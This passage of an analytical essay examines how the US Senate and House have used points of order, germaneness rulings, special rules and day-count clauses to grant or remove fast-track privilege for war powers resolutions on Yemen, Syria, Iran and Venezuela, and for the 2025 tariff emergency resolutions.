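S.J.Res. 54 went no further because House leaders were blocking votes on Yemen in the same weeks, and the resolution had no privilege in the House anyway. It expired when that Congress ended in January 2019.

### Amendments must be germane

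Unlike the 1976 arms export procedure, section 1013 allows amendments. Its clause providing that any such measure "shall be amendable" sets no limits on them. The scope of that clause first became an issue when S.J.Res. 54 reached the floor.

Read literally, the procedure let senators get around the filibuster on unrelated subjects. A senator could have offered an amendment on taxes or health care to a resolution about Yemen, and the Senate would have had to vote on it by simple majority. Majority Leader Mitch McConnell asked the presiding officer a series of questions about how expedited procedures work. The presiding officer replied that most laws creating them either ban amendments or restrict their content. He said the Senate gives up "unfettered debate and amendment" in return for a predictable process and a majority vote.

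Bob Corker, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, then made a point of order that amendments to these measures must be germane. The presiding officer put the question to the Senate because it was new, and the Senate agreed with Corker by 96 to 3.

The lopsided vote suggests that the limit suited nearly all senators. The resolution's supporters did not want an unrelated amendment to cause it to fail, and its opponents did not want it to become a way to pass other laws with 51 votes. The vote also showed that the Senate needs only one point of order and a majority vote to add a condition that Congress did not write into the statute, without the involvement of the House or the President.

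### How the House cost its own resolution a fast vote

Democrats took control of the House in January 2019, and their leaders wanted a vote on Yemen. On February 13 the House passed its own joint resolution, H.J.Res. 37, by 248 to 177. Because section 1013 covers measures introduced in either chamber, the Senate should then have been able to take it up under the fast-track procedure.

Just before the final vote, however, the Republicans had offered a motion to recommit, which is the minority party's last chance to change a bill. Their motion added language on combating antisemitism, which members would have found it hard to vote against, whatever they thought about Yemen. It passed by 424 to 0.

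The added words had no effect on the war, but they reportedly ended the resolution's privilege in the Senate. The Senate Parliamentarian, who advises the chamber on its rules, found them "too unrelated to the content of the underlying resolution," according to press reports that the Congressional Research Service cites. The Senate could still have taken up H.J.Res. 37 as an ordinary bill, but opponents could then have filibustered it. The Senate never acted on it.

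Section 1013 does not set out this penalty. The law does not prescribe a resolution's wording, and sponsors have written theirs in various ways, often with findings at the start and clauses at the end that preserve other kinds of military cooperation. The Parliamentarian had to infer how much unrelated material a resolution can contain before it stops being a war powers measure. Under laws that fix a resolution's text and ban amendments, opponents cannot add material that would make the measure lose its fast track.

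The sponsors had a replacement, S.J.Res. 7, which Sanders had introduced in the Senate with no language on antisemitism. Senators agreed unanimously to discharge the committee, debate the resolution for two hours and consider three named amendments. The Senate passed it on March 13, and the House passed it on April 4, seven weeks after passing its own version. President Trump vetoed it on April 16, and on May 2 the Senate fell well short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto.

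The delay did little damage because the House leadership was willing to schedule a second vote. If the leaders had refused, the sponsors could not have forced the House to take up S.J.Res. 7.

### What a vetoed resolution is worth

S.J.Res. 7 did not become law, so the President had no legal duty to follow it. Anderson argues that such a resolution can still matter in court. The executive branch claims it can use force without authorization partly because Presidents have often done so and Congress has seldom objected. Recorded votes in both chambers against a war are evidence that Congress does object. Government lawyers would find this evidence hard to dismiss, since they themselves cite nonbinding resolutions that support the President.

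Anderson also suggests that a resolution opposing the President might make courts more willing to hear these cases. Judges usually refuse to decide disputes about war powers, but several have suggested that they might if Congress and the President had reached a "constitutional impasse", and they have treated such a resolution as a sign of one. That possibility gives a President no immediate reason to bring forces home.

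The Yemen votes had a more concrete result. Supporters of the resolution could not override Trump's veto, but they later added limits on some US activities to the annual defense bills. Trump signed those bills because he needed the money and powers in them. The forced votes had shown that majorities in both chambers wanted to restrict US involvement, and the defense bills gave those majorities leverage.

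### The Venezuela point of order

On January 3, 2026, US forces entered Caracas and captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro in Operation Absolute Resolve. Kaine already had another resolution in committee, S.J.Res. 98, directing the removal of US forces from hostilities "within or against Venezuela". On January 8 the Senate discharged the committee by 52 to 47. Congress Docket (2026), a website that tracks legislation, lists the discharge as made under section 1013. Five Republicans voted with the Democrats, and the resolution would probably have passed if this majority had continued to support it.

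Trump and his Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, then appealed to the five personally. The Washington Times (2026) reported that two of them, Josh Hawley and Todd Young, changed sides. Young explained that Rubio had given him an assurance about when the President would seek authorization from Congress.

On January 14, Kaine moved to proceed to the resolution, according to the Congressional Record (2026), the official transcript of proceedings. Jim Risch, the Republican chair of the Foreign Relations Committee, made a point of order that the resolution was not entitled to privilege under section 1013 "due to U.S. troops not being engaged in hostilities". The presiding officer put the question to the Senate, which split 50 to 50. Three Republicans, Susan Collins, Lisa Murkowski and Rand Paul, voted with every Democrat against the point of order. Vice President Vance broke the tie to sustain it.

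Risch and Kaine disagreed over whether an exchange of letters showed that hostilities had ended. Risch had asked the administration to confirm that the operation was over and that US personnel were no longer involved in hostilities in Venezuela. Rubio replied that there were currently no US armed forces in Venezuela. Risch told the Senate that the operation was over and accused the resolution's supporters of trying to "stop something that isn't happening". Kaine said Rubio's reply confirmed neither of the things Risch had asked about. He argued that hostilities were continuing at sea, where US forces were striking boats, enforcing a blockade and seizing Venezuelan oil. He added that Trump had raised the possibility of capturing other Venezuelan officials in the same way.

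Kaine had the stronger argument. The resolution covered hostilities "against" Venezuela as well as within it, and a blockade does not require troops on the ground. The House committee that drafted the War Powers Resolution explained in 1973 that it chose "hostilities" over "armed conflict" because the word was broader and included confrontations in which nobody had yet fired but there was a clear danger of fighting. The Senate had also used section 1013 to discharge the same resolution six days earlier, when the raid was already over. However, a majority of the Senate can apply its own definition of "hostilities".

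The Senate had used the same method against the Persian Gulf authorizations in 1987 and 1988, and the Venezuela vote extended it to section 1013. That vote did not formally defeat the resolution, but without privilege its supporters would have needed 60 votes to bring it up, and they had 50.

The Republicans did not need the point of order to win that day, because a tied vote would have defeated Kaine's motion to proceed. They needed Vance's vote only because they chose the point of order, on which a tie would have let the resolution go ahead. They probably chose it partly because Hawley and Young found it easier to agree that the fighting had stopped than to vote directly against a resolution they had helped to advance the week before. The point of order also removed the resolution's privilege, so Kaine could not simply make the same motion again later.

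Section 1013 is especially hard to use against short operations. The committee has 10 days before anyone can move to discharge it, and a raid like the one in Caracas is over within hours. Kaine could get a vote five days after the raid only because he had introduced his resolution beforehand. If a senator waits for an attack before introducing a resolution, the vote will often come after the shooting has stopped. A majority can then argue that there are no hostilities left to end, even if the President is threatening to attack again.

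## The 2018 House rules on Yemen

House members tried twice to force a vote on the war in Yemen under section 7, in 2017 and in 2018. Republicans held the majority, and their leaders prevented both votes. In 2017 the sponsors gave up their resolution's privilege in return for a debate on a weaker measure. In 2018 the leaders removed the privilege of that year's resolution with one sentence in the special rule for a bill about wolves. A month later they used the special rule for a farm bill to do the same to every other Yemen resolution until the end of that Congress.

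### The exchange of 2017

On September 27, 2017, Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, introduced H.Con.Res. 81 with another Democrat, Mark Pocan, and two Republicans, Thomas Massie and Walter Jones. The resolution directed President Trump to remove US forces from hostilities in Yemen within 30 days, except those fighting Al Qaeda's branch there.

The sponsors and the leaders then negotiated. On October 11, as the Foreign Affairs Committee's 15 days were running out, the House agreed by unanimous consent that section 7 would not apply to the resolution before November 2, according to bill histories from the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica. The sponsors lost nothing, because the order kept the terms that would have held on October 13. On November 1, the day before the postponement ended, Dan Newhouse, a Republican on the Rules Committee, asked for a second order. It allowed an hour's debate on a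 different measure, H.Res. 599, and provided, with no end date, that section 7 "shall not apply to H.Con.Res. 81".

Newhouse also asked for unanimous consent, so any member, including Khanna and his allies, could have blocked the order by objecting. None did, and the resolution lost its privileged status by agreement. The Forum on the Arms Trade's *Yemen War Powers Resolution (2017-2018)* instead states that the House "stripped" the resolution of that status.

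The sponsors gave up their privilege under threat, according to Jim McGovern, a supporter of the resolution and the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee in 2018. When the House debated H.Res. 599 on November 13, 2017, he said that Republican leaders had threatened a special rule that would have stopped Khanna from ever calling up his resolution (Congressional Record, *Expressing the Sense of the House with Respect to United States Policy*, 2017). Khanna said that the negotiations "were in good faith". The two statements are compatible. If the leaders had the votes for such a rule, the sponsors would have lost their privilege either way, and an agreement at least gave them a debate.

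The House adopted H.Res. 599 by 366 to 30. It expressed the House's opinion but did not direct the President to do anything. Khanna valued its preamble for acknowledging that the United States was refueling Saudi coalition warplanes and sharing intelligence. The preamble also stated, in a second passage he valued, that Congress had not specifically authorized force against parties to the civil war whom the 2001 and 2002 authorizations did not already cover. The resolution also condemned Iran for arming the Houthis and supported the Saudi coalition's promises to improve its targeting. *The House Resolution on Yemen is a Stinker*, an article in the left-wing journal New Politics, complained that the resolution "could have been written by the Saudi kingdom's lawyers and publicists".

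Sponsors had often given up the statutory procedure in exchange for negotiated terms, as with Bosnia in 1998 and Iraq and Syria in 2015. In those cases they still got a vote on their own resolution, but in 2017 they got one only on a substitute that nearly everyone could support, so the vote did not show how many members wanted to end US help for the Saudi campaign. Khanna told disappointed peace groups that a body of 435 members had to find a consensus. He also said that this was the House's first floor debate on Yemen, more than two years after the Saudi bombing began.

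### The wolf bill

H.Con.Res. 81 had permanently lost its privilege, but Khanna could still introduce another resolution and start a new 15-day clock. In September 2018 he introduced H.Con.Res. 138, which stated that Congress had never authorized US support for the Saudi-led forces and directed the President to end that support. By mid-November it had more than 80 cosponsors from both parties, including Steny Hoyer, the second-ranking House Democrat, and the senior Democrats on the Foreign Affairs, Armed Services and Appropriations committees.

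The House then left for the midterm election campaign. While members were away, Saudi agents killed Jamal Khashoggi, the committee's 15 days ran out, and the Republicans lost their majority, though they kept control of the House until January 3, 2019. The first special rule they brought to the floor after the recess was H.Res. 1142.

Its main purpose was to bring up the Manage our Wolves Act, a bill to take the gray wolf off the endangered species list in the 48 contiguous states. It allowed an hour of debate and no amendments. Two other sections covered how the House would conduct its sessions during Thanksgiving week. Section 4, the last, provided that section 7 of the War Powers Resolution "shall not apply to House Concurrent Resolution 138".

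Members had about a day to find this sentence and organize against it. A House Rules Committee draft of the rule is marked 1:30 p.m. on Tuesday, November 13. When the committee met, McGovern moved to strike section 4 and lost six to two. The committee's report on the rule, *Providing for Consideration of the Bill (H.R. 6784)* (2018), restates the section in one sentence and gives no reason for it.

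Newhouse presented the rule on the floor on Wednesday. In his opening speech, he talked about wolves but did not mention Yemen, and he put two letters from his state's wildlife department into the record. McGovern raised Yemen when his turn came. Members could not offer an amendment to remove section 4 because Newhouse controlled the time and, as is usual, yielded it "for the purpose of debate only". Opponents could remove the section only by defeating the whole rule or by defeating the previous question, a motion to end debate and vote at once. When that motion fails, its opponents take control of the floor and can propose changes.

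The House ordered the previous question without a roll call. Shortly after 5 p.m. it adopted the rule by 201 to 187, according to the Congressional Record's *Providing for Consideration of H.R. 6784, Manage Our Wolves Act* (2018). Fifteen Republicans voted against it and six Democrats voted for it. Seven members, five of them Democrats, switched their votes from yes to no. Some may not have known at first what the rule contained.

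### The farm bill

H.Res. 1142 applied to only one resolution, so any member could still introduce a new one on Yemen and wait 15 days. House leaders closed this gap in December.

The House was about to vote on the final version of the farm bill, a bipartisan five-year renewal of agricultural and food aid programs. Late on Tuesday, December 11, Republican leaders added a second section to the bill's special rule, H.Res. 1176. Under the new section, section 7 of the War Powers Resolution would not apply to any section 5(c) resolution "with respect to the Republic of Yemen" for the rest of that Congress. The House took up the rule a little after noon the next day and adopted it soon after 2 p.m. The Senate voted that same day to take up its own Yemen resolution.

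This rule was harder for Democrats to oppose than the one in November because it also covered the farm bill. Few Democrats liked the wolf bill, but many wanted the farm bill because negotiators had dropped more than $20 billion in food aid cuts that the House had originally passed. McGovern planned to vote for the farm bill, but he urged members to defeat the rule and then adopt another that dealt only with farming. This would probably have delayed the farm bill by a day or two. Khanna told the House that a farm bill had "absolutely nothing" to do with the war in Yemen.

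In the December debate, Pete Sessions, the Republican chair of the Rules Committee, took responsibility, telling the House, "I did make that decision." He said he was preventing a vote, not debate, and that the committee sometimes had to use its authority this way. He added that McGovern, who was about to succeed him as chair, would soon learn this.

Before voting on the rule, the House approved the previous question on a party-line vote, with 220 Republicans in favor and 191 Democrats opposed. Minutes later, 18 of those Republicans voted against the rule and five of the Democrats voted for it, and it passed by 206 to 203, according to the Congressional Record's *Providing for Consideration of Conference Report on H.R. 2* (2018). By supporting the previous question, the 18 had helped end the only chance to amend the rule. McGovern had announced that if the House defeated the previous question,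 he would bring up a bill to fund the government, so a Republican who cared about Yemen had little reason to help him. But the two votes also fit the general pattern that members are most loyal to their party on the most technical questions.

### How few votes would have changed the result

| | H.Res. 1142 | H.Res. 1176 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | November 14, 2018 | December 12, 2018 |
| Bill it brought up | Manage our Wolves Act | Farm bill |
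| Resolutions that lost privilege | H.Con.Res. 138 | All on Yemen until January 2019 |
| Result | 201–187 | 206–203 |
| Democrats in favor | 6 | 5 |
| Republicans against | 15 | 18 |
| Did not vote | 17 Democrats, 25 Republicans | 7 Democrats, 17 Republicans |
| Switches needed to defeat it | 7 | 2 |

A tie defeats a special rule, and each member who switches sides narrows the margin by two votes. Defeating the November rule would have taken seven switches, which would have tied the vote at 194 to 194. Defeating the December rule would have taken two, which would have made the vote 204 to 205.

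The Democrats who crossed over mattered more in December than in November. If the six in November had voted with their party, the rule would still have passed by 195 to 193, and its opponents would have needed one more Republican to join them to defeat it. If the five in December had voted with their party, the rule would have failed by 201 to 208. HuffPost reported at the time that these five had saved the Republicans from defeat. One was Collin Peterson, the senior Democrat on the Agriculture Committee and his party's chief House negotiator on the farm bill. The others were Jim Costa, Al Lawson, Dutch Ruppersberger and David Scott. Peterson and Costa had also voted for the rule in November.

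Attendance could also have changed the outcome, though full attendance would probably have helped the leaders, because more Republicans than Democrats were absent on both days. In December, three more votes against the rule would have produced a tie, and seven Democrats were absent. So was Walter Jones, one of the original Republican sponsors, who had called the rule "a slap in the face to both the Constitution and the War Powers Act", as The American Conservative's *Congress Has a Chance to Reject the War on Yemen* (2018) reported.

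This arithmetic makes the rules look easier to defeat than they were. Leaders count votes in advance, and once they expect to win, they can let some members defect. If two more Republicans had threatened to vote no in December, the leaders could have pressured any of the 18 who voted no. The leaders were clearly watching the count, because Speaker Paul Ryan, who like most Speakers seldom voted, voted for the rule after not voting on the previous question a few minutes earlier.

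The 18 Republicans also may not all have objected to the Yemen provision. Massie did, and in a speech on the morning of the vote, *Congress Continues to Exceed Lowest Expectations* (2018), he told the House that it violated the Constitution and the War Powers Resolution. Others may have been voting against the farm bill. Khanna claimed that dozens of Republicans would have joined the Democrats in a vote on Yemen itself, and that the leaders had blocked that vote because they knew this. Nobody can check his claim, because the House never held the vote on Yemen.

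The rule also protected Republicans who were uneasy about the war, because they could truthfully say they had voted to debate a farm bill. A vote against Khanna's resolution, two months after Khashoggi's murder, would have been harder to explain.

### The case for the rules

Like the Defense Department, the leaders argued that US forces were not in hostilities in Yemen, so section 7 did not apply. Ed Royce, the Republican chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, had made this case most fully in the 2017 debate. Royce said Americans were giving the Saudis logistical help but were not fighting the Houthis. US operations against Al Qaeda in Yemen were separate, and Congress had authorized them in 2001.

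Royce added that the United States gives many other governments the same kind of support, so if refueling a partner's aircraft counted as hostilities, a single member could force a House vote on many military partnerships. He accepted that Congress should oversee this support but thought the War Powers Resolution was the wrong way to do it.

In November 2018 Newhouse added that the refueling had ended, as the administration had announced the week before. He told the House that the resolution would cut off support the United States no longer gave, so the Defense Department would not have to change anything even if both chambers passed it. He also said that Democrats would take over the House within weeks and could then hold whatever hearings and votes they liked. In December he and Sessions also argued for delay because members were to receive a classified briefing on Yemen the next morning.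 Both men promised that the House could still act if the facts called for it.

The resolution's supporters answered the legal argument by citing Section 8(c) of the law, which defines the "introduction" of US forces to include assigning their members to "command, coordinate, participate in the movement of, or accompany" foreign forces that are in hostilities. Khanna argued that refueling Saudi planes was plainly a way of coordinating with a foreign military. The law's drafters wanted to stop the country from being gradually drawn into other countries' wars, as it had been in Vietnam, where US advisers arrived years before US combat units.

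This is a good argument, but it has a gap. Section 8(c) defines "introduction", a word the law uses when it requires the President to consult Congress and send reports. Section 5(c) does not use that word and applies when US forces "are engaged in hostilities". Khanna therefore also had to show that Congress meant the two provisions to cover the same situations. That is plausible, since it would be odd if the law made the President report a deployment but gave Congress no power to end it. Royce could reply that the law already does this for deployments that involve no fighting.

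The end of refueling strengthened the leaders' case but did not settle it. Pocan and Lloyd Doggett, a Texas Democrat, said the United States was also helping the coalition choose targets and supplying its bombs and spare parts. Arms sales are not hostilities on any ordinary reading, but help with targeting is closer to hostilities because it contributes directly to particular strikes.

The rules count against the view that section 7 never applied, because the leaders would then have had no need to suspend it. The published index to the proceedings of the U.S. Congress lists both rules as an "exemption" from requirements of the War Powers Resolution. The leaders could have waited for Khanna to move to discharge the committee and then argued that the motion was out of order. Adding a sentence to a special rule instead let them avoid that argument, as well as a ruling by the presiding officer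 on whether US forces were in hostilities, which Khanna could have appealed to the full House.

Newhouse's practical points were weaker. Members who thought the resolution would change nothing could have voted against it, so this hardly justified preventing the vote. The House also had time for a vote. McGovern noted that it was going to spend until Friday on the wolf bill. Supporters disputed that waiting until January was harmless. United Nations officials were warning that 14 million people, half the population of Yemen, faced famine, and Khanna told the House that thousands of children would die if it waited. McGovern also asked what would happen if members learned something at the briefing that changed their minds. The rule would already have removed their right to force a vote, so they would have had to depend on the same leaders to schedule one, which those leaders never did.

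Senator Tim Kaine, who supported the Senate's Yemen resolution, told reporters that the December rule was "kind of a chicken move", according to the Washington Examiner (2018).

### Whether it was unprecedented

McGovern repeatedly called the November rule unprecedented. Khanna said that no Speaker and majority had ever before denied a member a vote on war and peace, and that the rule made the War Powers Resolution ineffectual.

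Both parties had allowed such votes when they held the majority, even on resolutions that had no chance of passing. In March 2010, under a Democratic majority, McGovern himself presented a special rule that gave three hours of debate to a resolution on leaving Afghanistan (Congressional Record, 2010). A year later, under a Republican majority, Pete Sessions asked to bring up another Afghanistan resolution (Congressional Record, *Making in Order Consideration of H. Con. Res. 28*, 2011), and seven years after that he decided to block the votes on Yemen.

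The House had switched off the procedure before, however. The 1993 rule on Somalia restricted the fast procedures for the rest of that year, and the order of November 2017 used almost the same words as section 4. The 2018 rules differed because the sponsors got nothing in return. In 1993 the House restricted the procedure while voting on a withdrawal resolution, and in 2017 the sponsors consented and received a debate. In 2018 the majority acted over the sponsors' objections and offered them no other vote. McGovern seems to have been right in his narrower claim that either the privileged resolutions or "a negotiated substitute" had always come before the House.

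### Whether the statute allowed it

The two rules appear to use the "otherwise determine" exception in section 7, although neither cites it and neither Newhouse nor Sessions relied on it in the debates.

On the wider reading of the exception, a chamber can change the procedure and not just the dates, so the House was free to adopt the 2018 rules. House Republicans had held this view for years. In their 2010 guide, *"Fast-Track" Under the War Powers Resolution*, the Rules Committee's Republicans stated that the House "reserves the right to change these procedures", and listed a special rule as one way to do so. The Wilson Center's *War Funding Vote Allowed Dignified Debate*, a column from the same year, went further, arguing that a special rule always overrides the regular order and that the Rules Committee breaks neither House rules nor the war powers law when it creates a new procedure.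 The column was defending the committee for giving privilege to resolutions that did not meet the law's conditions, but the same reasoning allows the committee to take privilege away from resolutions that do.

Massie disagreed, and the text gives him some support. The exception applies to particular deadlines, but both rules suspended all of section 7, including the parts on settling differences with the Senate, which have no exception. The December rule also covered resolutions that nobody had yet introduced. The law arguably allows a chamber to take longer over a particular resolution, but not to exempt a whole war in advance.

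The law requires the yeas and nays, a vote that lists each member by name. In November the presiding officer announced after a voice vote that the ayes appeared to have it. The House held a roll call, and so met the requirement, only because McGovern, the rule's chief opponent, demanded the yeas and nays. In December he asked instead for a "recorded vote", which also lists every name but is a separate category under House rules. It is hard to imagine anyone overturning the rule over that difference.

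Under the narrowest reading of the exception, "otherwise determine" allows the House only to choose a later deadline. That would still have been enough to prevent a vote, because every pending resolution expired on January 3, 2019, and the House could have chosen a deadline after that date. In the last weeks of any Congress, the House could block a vote in the same way. The leaders could also rely on each chamber's constitutional power to set its own rules.

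### The vote in 2019

Newhouse had predicted that the Democrats would be able to hold a vote on Yemen once they took over. They took control on January 3, 2019, and McGovern became chair of the Rules Committee. On February 13, 41 days later, the House took up H.J.Res. 37 under a special rule, H.Res. 122 (Congressional Record, *Removal of United States Armed Forces from Hostilities in Yemen*, 2019), and passed the joint resolution.

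As a joint resolution, H.J.Res. 37 had no guaranteed vote in the House. It reached the floor because the new majority wanted to pass it and wrote a special rule for it.

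## House rules since 2019 that remove privilege or stop the clock

Nearly all the Democrats who took over the House in January 2019 had voted against the Yemen rules. In little more than a year, they adopted three rules that suspended section 7, two for resolutions on Syria and one for measures on Iran. Jim McGovern, who had called the first Yemen rule unprecedented, chaired the committee that wrote the three new rules. Unlike the 2018 rules, each gave supporters of withdrawal a chance at a vote.

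Since 2023, Republican majorities have also used day-count rules, which leave the statute in force but stop certain days from counting toward its deadlines. One applies to war powers resolutions whenever the House is on a break. In 2025, House leaders used other day-count rules to prevent votes on President Trump's tariffs.

### Two resolutions on Syria

Tulsi Gabbard, a Hawaii Democrat and presidential candidate, introduced H.Con.Res. 70 on October 31, 2019. It directed President Trump to remove US forces from hostilities in Syria that Congress had not authorized. House leaders might not have welcomed a vote that Al-Monitor's *Tulsi Gabbard lays groundwork to force divisive vote on Syria withdrawal* (2019) called divisive. Most Democrats had voted earlier that month to criticize Trump for pulling troops back from northern Syria, so a vote on leaving the country altogether would have been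 awkward for them.

On November 14, the last of the committee's 15 days, the House took up H.Res. 695, a special rule for a bill to renew the Export-Import Bank. According to the Congressional Record's *Providing for Consideration of HR. 4863, United States Export Finance Agency Act* (2019), section 5 of the rule let Gabbard move to discharge the committee only on November 21. It also provided that section 7 would not apply to her resolution for the rest of that Congress, which had more than 13 months left.

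Mark DeSaulnier, who presented the rule for the Democrats, told the House about the first part but left out the second. Rob Woodall, who spoke for the Republicans, complained about a provision hidden "deep within" the rule, but he meant the extension of a committee on modernizing Congress. He predicted that many Democrats would vote for the rule without reading it.

Gabbard does not appear to have made her motion on November 21. That day she introduced a second resolution with the same title, H.Con.Res. 77, which started a new 15-day clock. House leaders responded with H.Res. 739, the special rule for a bill against insider trading. Section 2(a) reserved December 11 for a motion by Gabbard, and section 2(b) stopped section 7 from applying to H.Con.Res. 77. The House adopted the rule on December 4, one day before the committee's time ran out, by 225 to 196, according to LegiList (2019).

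The resolution's history in LegiScan's *US HCR77* (2019) ends on December 4, so Gabbard seems not to have used the second date either. From December 12, the resolution had neither a reserved date nor the statute's protection.

### What the Syria rules took away

Without H.Res. 739, any member could have moved to discharge the committee on any day the House was in session starting December 6. Under the rule, only Gabbard could do so, and only on December 11.

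The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 739* (2019) also protected her motion by allowing it "without intervention of any point of order", so nobody could have blocked it by arguing that US forces in Syria were not in hostilities. It allowed 20 minutes of debate and then a vote, with no other motion in between. A sponsor unsure of the legal argument might have accepted one protected attempt in place of an open-ended right that opponents could dispute.

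The reserved dates suggest that the leaders had discussed terms with Gabbard, but nobody explained section 2(b) when the House debated the rule. Ed Perlmutter, who presented the rule for the Democrats, described the December 11 motion but did not mention that section 7 would stop applying. Section 2(b) was most likely meant to control the timing. Without it, any member could have made the motion on another day, and the leaders would have had to be ready for it every day the House was in session.

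Nobody objected to section 2(b) in that debate. Woodall opposed the rule because he wanted the House to act on benefits for military widows and on the annual defense bill. According to the Congressional Record, he proposed adding a third section and told members to "keep section 2 of the rule". His party had used the same device against the Yemen resolutions a year earlier.

The provision was public. The Rules Committee's published summary described it, according to the Congressional Record's *Correction To Page D1316* (2019), and the clerk read the whole rule aloud before the debate. But a member who heard only the speeches would have thought the rule just gave Gabbard a vote.

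### All measures on Iran

On January 2, 2020, a US drone strike in Iraq killed Qasem Soleimani, one of Iran's most powerful generals. A week later, House Democrats brought up H.Con.Res. 83, a section 5(c) resolution directing the President to stop using US forces in hostilities against Iran. The special rule, H.Res. 781, allowed two hours of debate and no floor amendments. Section 2 of the rule provided that section 7 of the War Powers Resolution would not apply for the rest of that Congress "to a measure respecting Iran".

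This rule was broader than either Syria rule. Like the December 2018 rule on Yemen, it covered resolutions that nobody had yet written. If fighting with Iran had resumed that summer, no House member could have used section 7 to force another vote before January 2021.

The House adopted the rule by 226 to 193, according to the Congressional Record's *Providing for Consideration of H. Con. Res. 83, Iran War Powers Resolution* (2020). One Republican, Matt Gaetz, voted for it, and one Democrat, Joe Cunningham, voted against it. McGovern's opening speech presenting the rule did not mention section 2. The House Committee on Rules restated the section in one sentence of its report.

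Tom Cole, the senior Republican on the Rules Committee, told the House, "Let's just follow the War Powers Resolution." He proposed that the Foreign Affairs Committee study the measure on the statutory timetable and that the House vote within a few weeks. He and another Republican, Debbie Lesko, complained that Rules Committee members had received the text 45 minutes before their meeting. Neither pointed out that the rule would prevent anyone from following the statutory timetable on Iran for the next year.

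The Democrats had a good reason to write special terms for this resolution. In 2019 the Republicans had added language on antisemitism to the House's Yemen resolution, which then lost its fast vote in the Senate. Ro Khanna told Vanity Fair, in an article that McGovern put into the record, that the leaders were looking for a way to stop this from happening again. The rule prevented a repeat by allowing no other motion before the final vote. Under the rule, the House also voted within seven days of the strike, sooner than section 7 requires.

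None of this explains section 2, because the House could have protected H.Con.Res. 83 and voted on it quickly without giving up forced votes on later resolutions. The leaders may have wanted to stop Republicans from bringing up a competing resolution, or to stop members of their own party from demanding another vote at a bad moment.

Section 2 did not restrict House leaders. When they wanted a vote on the Senate's joint resolution on Iran in March 2020, they scheduled one, and the House passed the resolution. In 2018, Pete Sessions predicted that McGovern would soon learn why the Rules Committee sometimes prevents a vote. By January 2020, McGovern had managed a rule with almost the same wording as the ones he had opposed, though only after securing a vote on the war that prompted it.

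Later majorities have not always removed privilege. In March 2023, under a Republican majority, the House made an order under which Michael McCaul, the chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, called up a resolution on leaving Syria the same day (Congressional Record, *Syria War Powers Resolution*, 2023). The House rejected the resolution by more than three to one.

### Days that do not count during a recess

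House members spend much of the year away from Washington, during breaks called district work periods. The House still holds pro forma sessions every few days, but it normally does no business at them.

On January 3, 2025, the House adopted H.Res. 5, the rules package for the new Congress. Section 2(g) added a clause providing that each day in a district work period "shall not constitute" a calendar day for purposes of section 7 (Congressional Record, 2025). The Speaker can designate these periods without a further vote.

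The House rules of 2023 already included the same power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Floor Proceedings in the 118th Congress (2023-2024)*. In 2025 the House moved it from a separate order into the standing rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Floor Proceedings in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)*. A separate order expires with the Congress that adopts it. Standing rules expire too, but a new House normally readopts the old ones with some changes, so the clause will probably last until a majority decides to remove it.

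The clause also stops the clock for several procedures unrelated to war, including resolutions of inquiry, which request information from the executive branch. This makes it look more like a general rule about recesses than one aimed at section 7. There is also a fair argument for the clause, since a committee can't do much with a resolution while its members are away. Without the clause, a sponsor could introduce a resolution on the last day before a long break, and the committee's time to consider it would run out before members returned.

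The War Powers Resolution sets its deadlines in calendar days, which keep running when a chamber does not meet. The clause undoes this for both the committee and floor deadlines.

### An August recess, worked through

Suppose a member introduces a section 5(c) resolution on Thursday, July 22, 2027. The House leaves that evening, and the Speaker designates July 23 through September 6 as a district work period. These recess dates are hypothetical, but the August break usually lasts about this long. The table counts the day of introduction as day 1.

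| | Without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | July 22 | July 22 |
| Day 2 | July 23 | September 7 |
| Day 15, the committee's deadline | August 5 | September 20 |
| First chance to move to discharge | September 7 | September 21 |
| Days since introduction | 47 | 61 |

The clause delays the vote by two weeks rather than the whole summer, because nobody could have made the motion during the recess anyway. Two weeks is about the most it can add for one recess, because the delay is the length of the break or the number of days left on the committee's clock, whichever is shorter. A sponsor who introduces a resolution ten days before the House leaves loses only about five days.

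A two-week delay can still matter because the clause does not stop the President's 60-day limit, which runs under a different section of the law. If the President had reported the start of hostilities on July 22, that limit would expire on September 20. Without the clause, the House could vote on September 7, with 13 days left. The clause would delay the first possible vote until the day after the limit expired, when the President should already have ended hostilities or might be claiming that the limit did not apply.

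Each break stops the clock again, so several in a row would add to the delay. The Speaker can also lengthen a break. In the autumn of 2025, during a government shutdown, the House held no votes from September 19 to November 12. If the Speaker designates all of such a break, a resolution introduced the day before it starts will still have 14 days to wait when the break ends.

The clause is also hard to reconcile with the "otherwise determine" exception, which calls for a recorded vote of the chamber. Under the clause, the House votes once, at the start of a Congress, and the Speaker then chooses which days count. A supporter could reply that the House's power over its own rules lets it give such choices to the Speaker.

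A separate order in the same package helps sponsors by barring members, in 2025 and 2026, from moving to table a motion to discharge a war powers measure. H.Res. 5 therefore lets the Speaker delay a forced vote but makes the vote harder to avoid once the deadline has passed.

### The tariff rules of 2025

The most aggressive day-count rules concerned the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which lets Congress end, by joint resolution, an emergency the President has declared. Its drafters modeled its timetable on section 7, allowing 15 calendar days in committee and three for the floor vote. They also copied the exception that lets a chamber decide otherwise "by the yeas and nays".

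Congress meant to make itself review emergencies regularly. During the House debate in 1975, Romano Mazzoli, a Kentucky Democrat, said members were "consciously and deliberately forcing ourselves to come to grips periodically" with them. The act provides that each chamber "shall meet to consider a vote" every six months while an emergency lasts. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has treated this as an opportunity to vote, not a duty. A Senate committee reviewed President Carter's emergency over Iran in two six-month periods in a row, around 1980. The research service found no public record of another such discussion until the Congress of 2005 and 2006, when a House member introduced a resolution to end an emergency.

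The forced vote on a member's resolution was therefore the part of the act that still worked. In 2025, Trump used emergency declarations to justify tariffs, first on Canada, Mexico and China and then on most of the world. Democrats prepared resolutions to end those emergencies.

In March, House Republicans used the special rule for a government funding bill to provide that, for the first group of tariffs, no day in the rest of that year's session would count as a calendar day under the act. In April, they used the rule for a budget resolution to do the same for the worldwide tariffs through September 30. In September, they extended the block to January 31, 2026.

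Unlike the district work period clause, which excludes days when members are away, these rules excluded days when the House was meeting and voting. The committee's 15 days could not run out, so no member could move to discharge it. This had the same effect as suspending the procedure, although the rules left the statute formally in force and changed only the meaning of "day".

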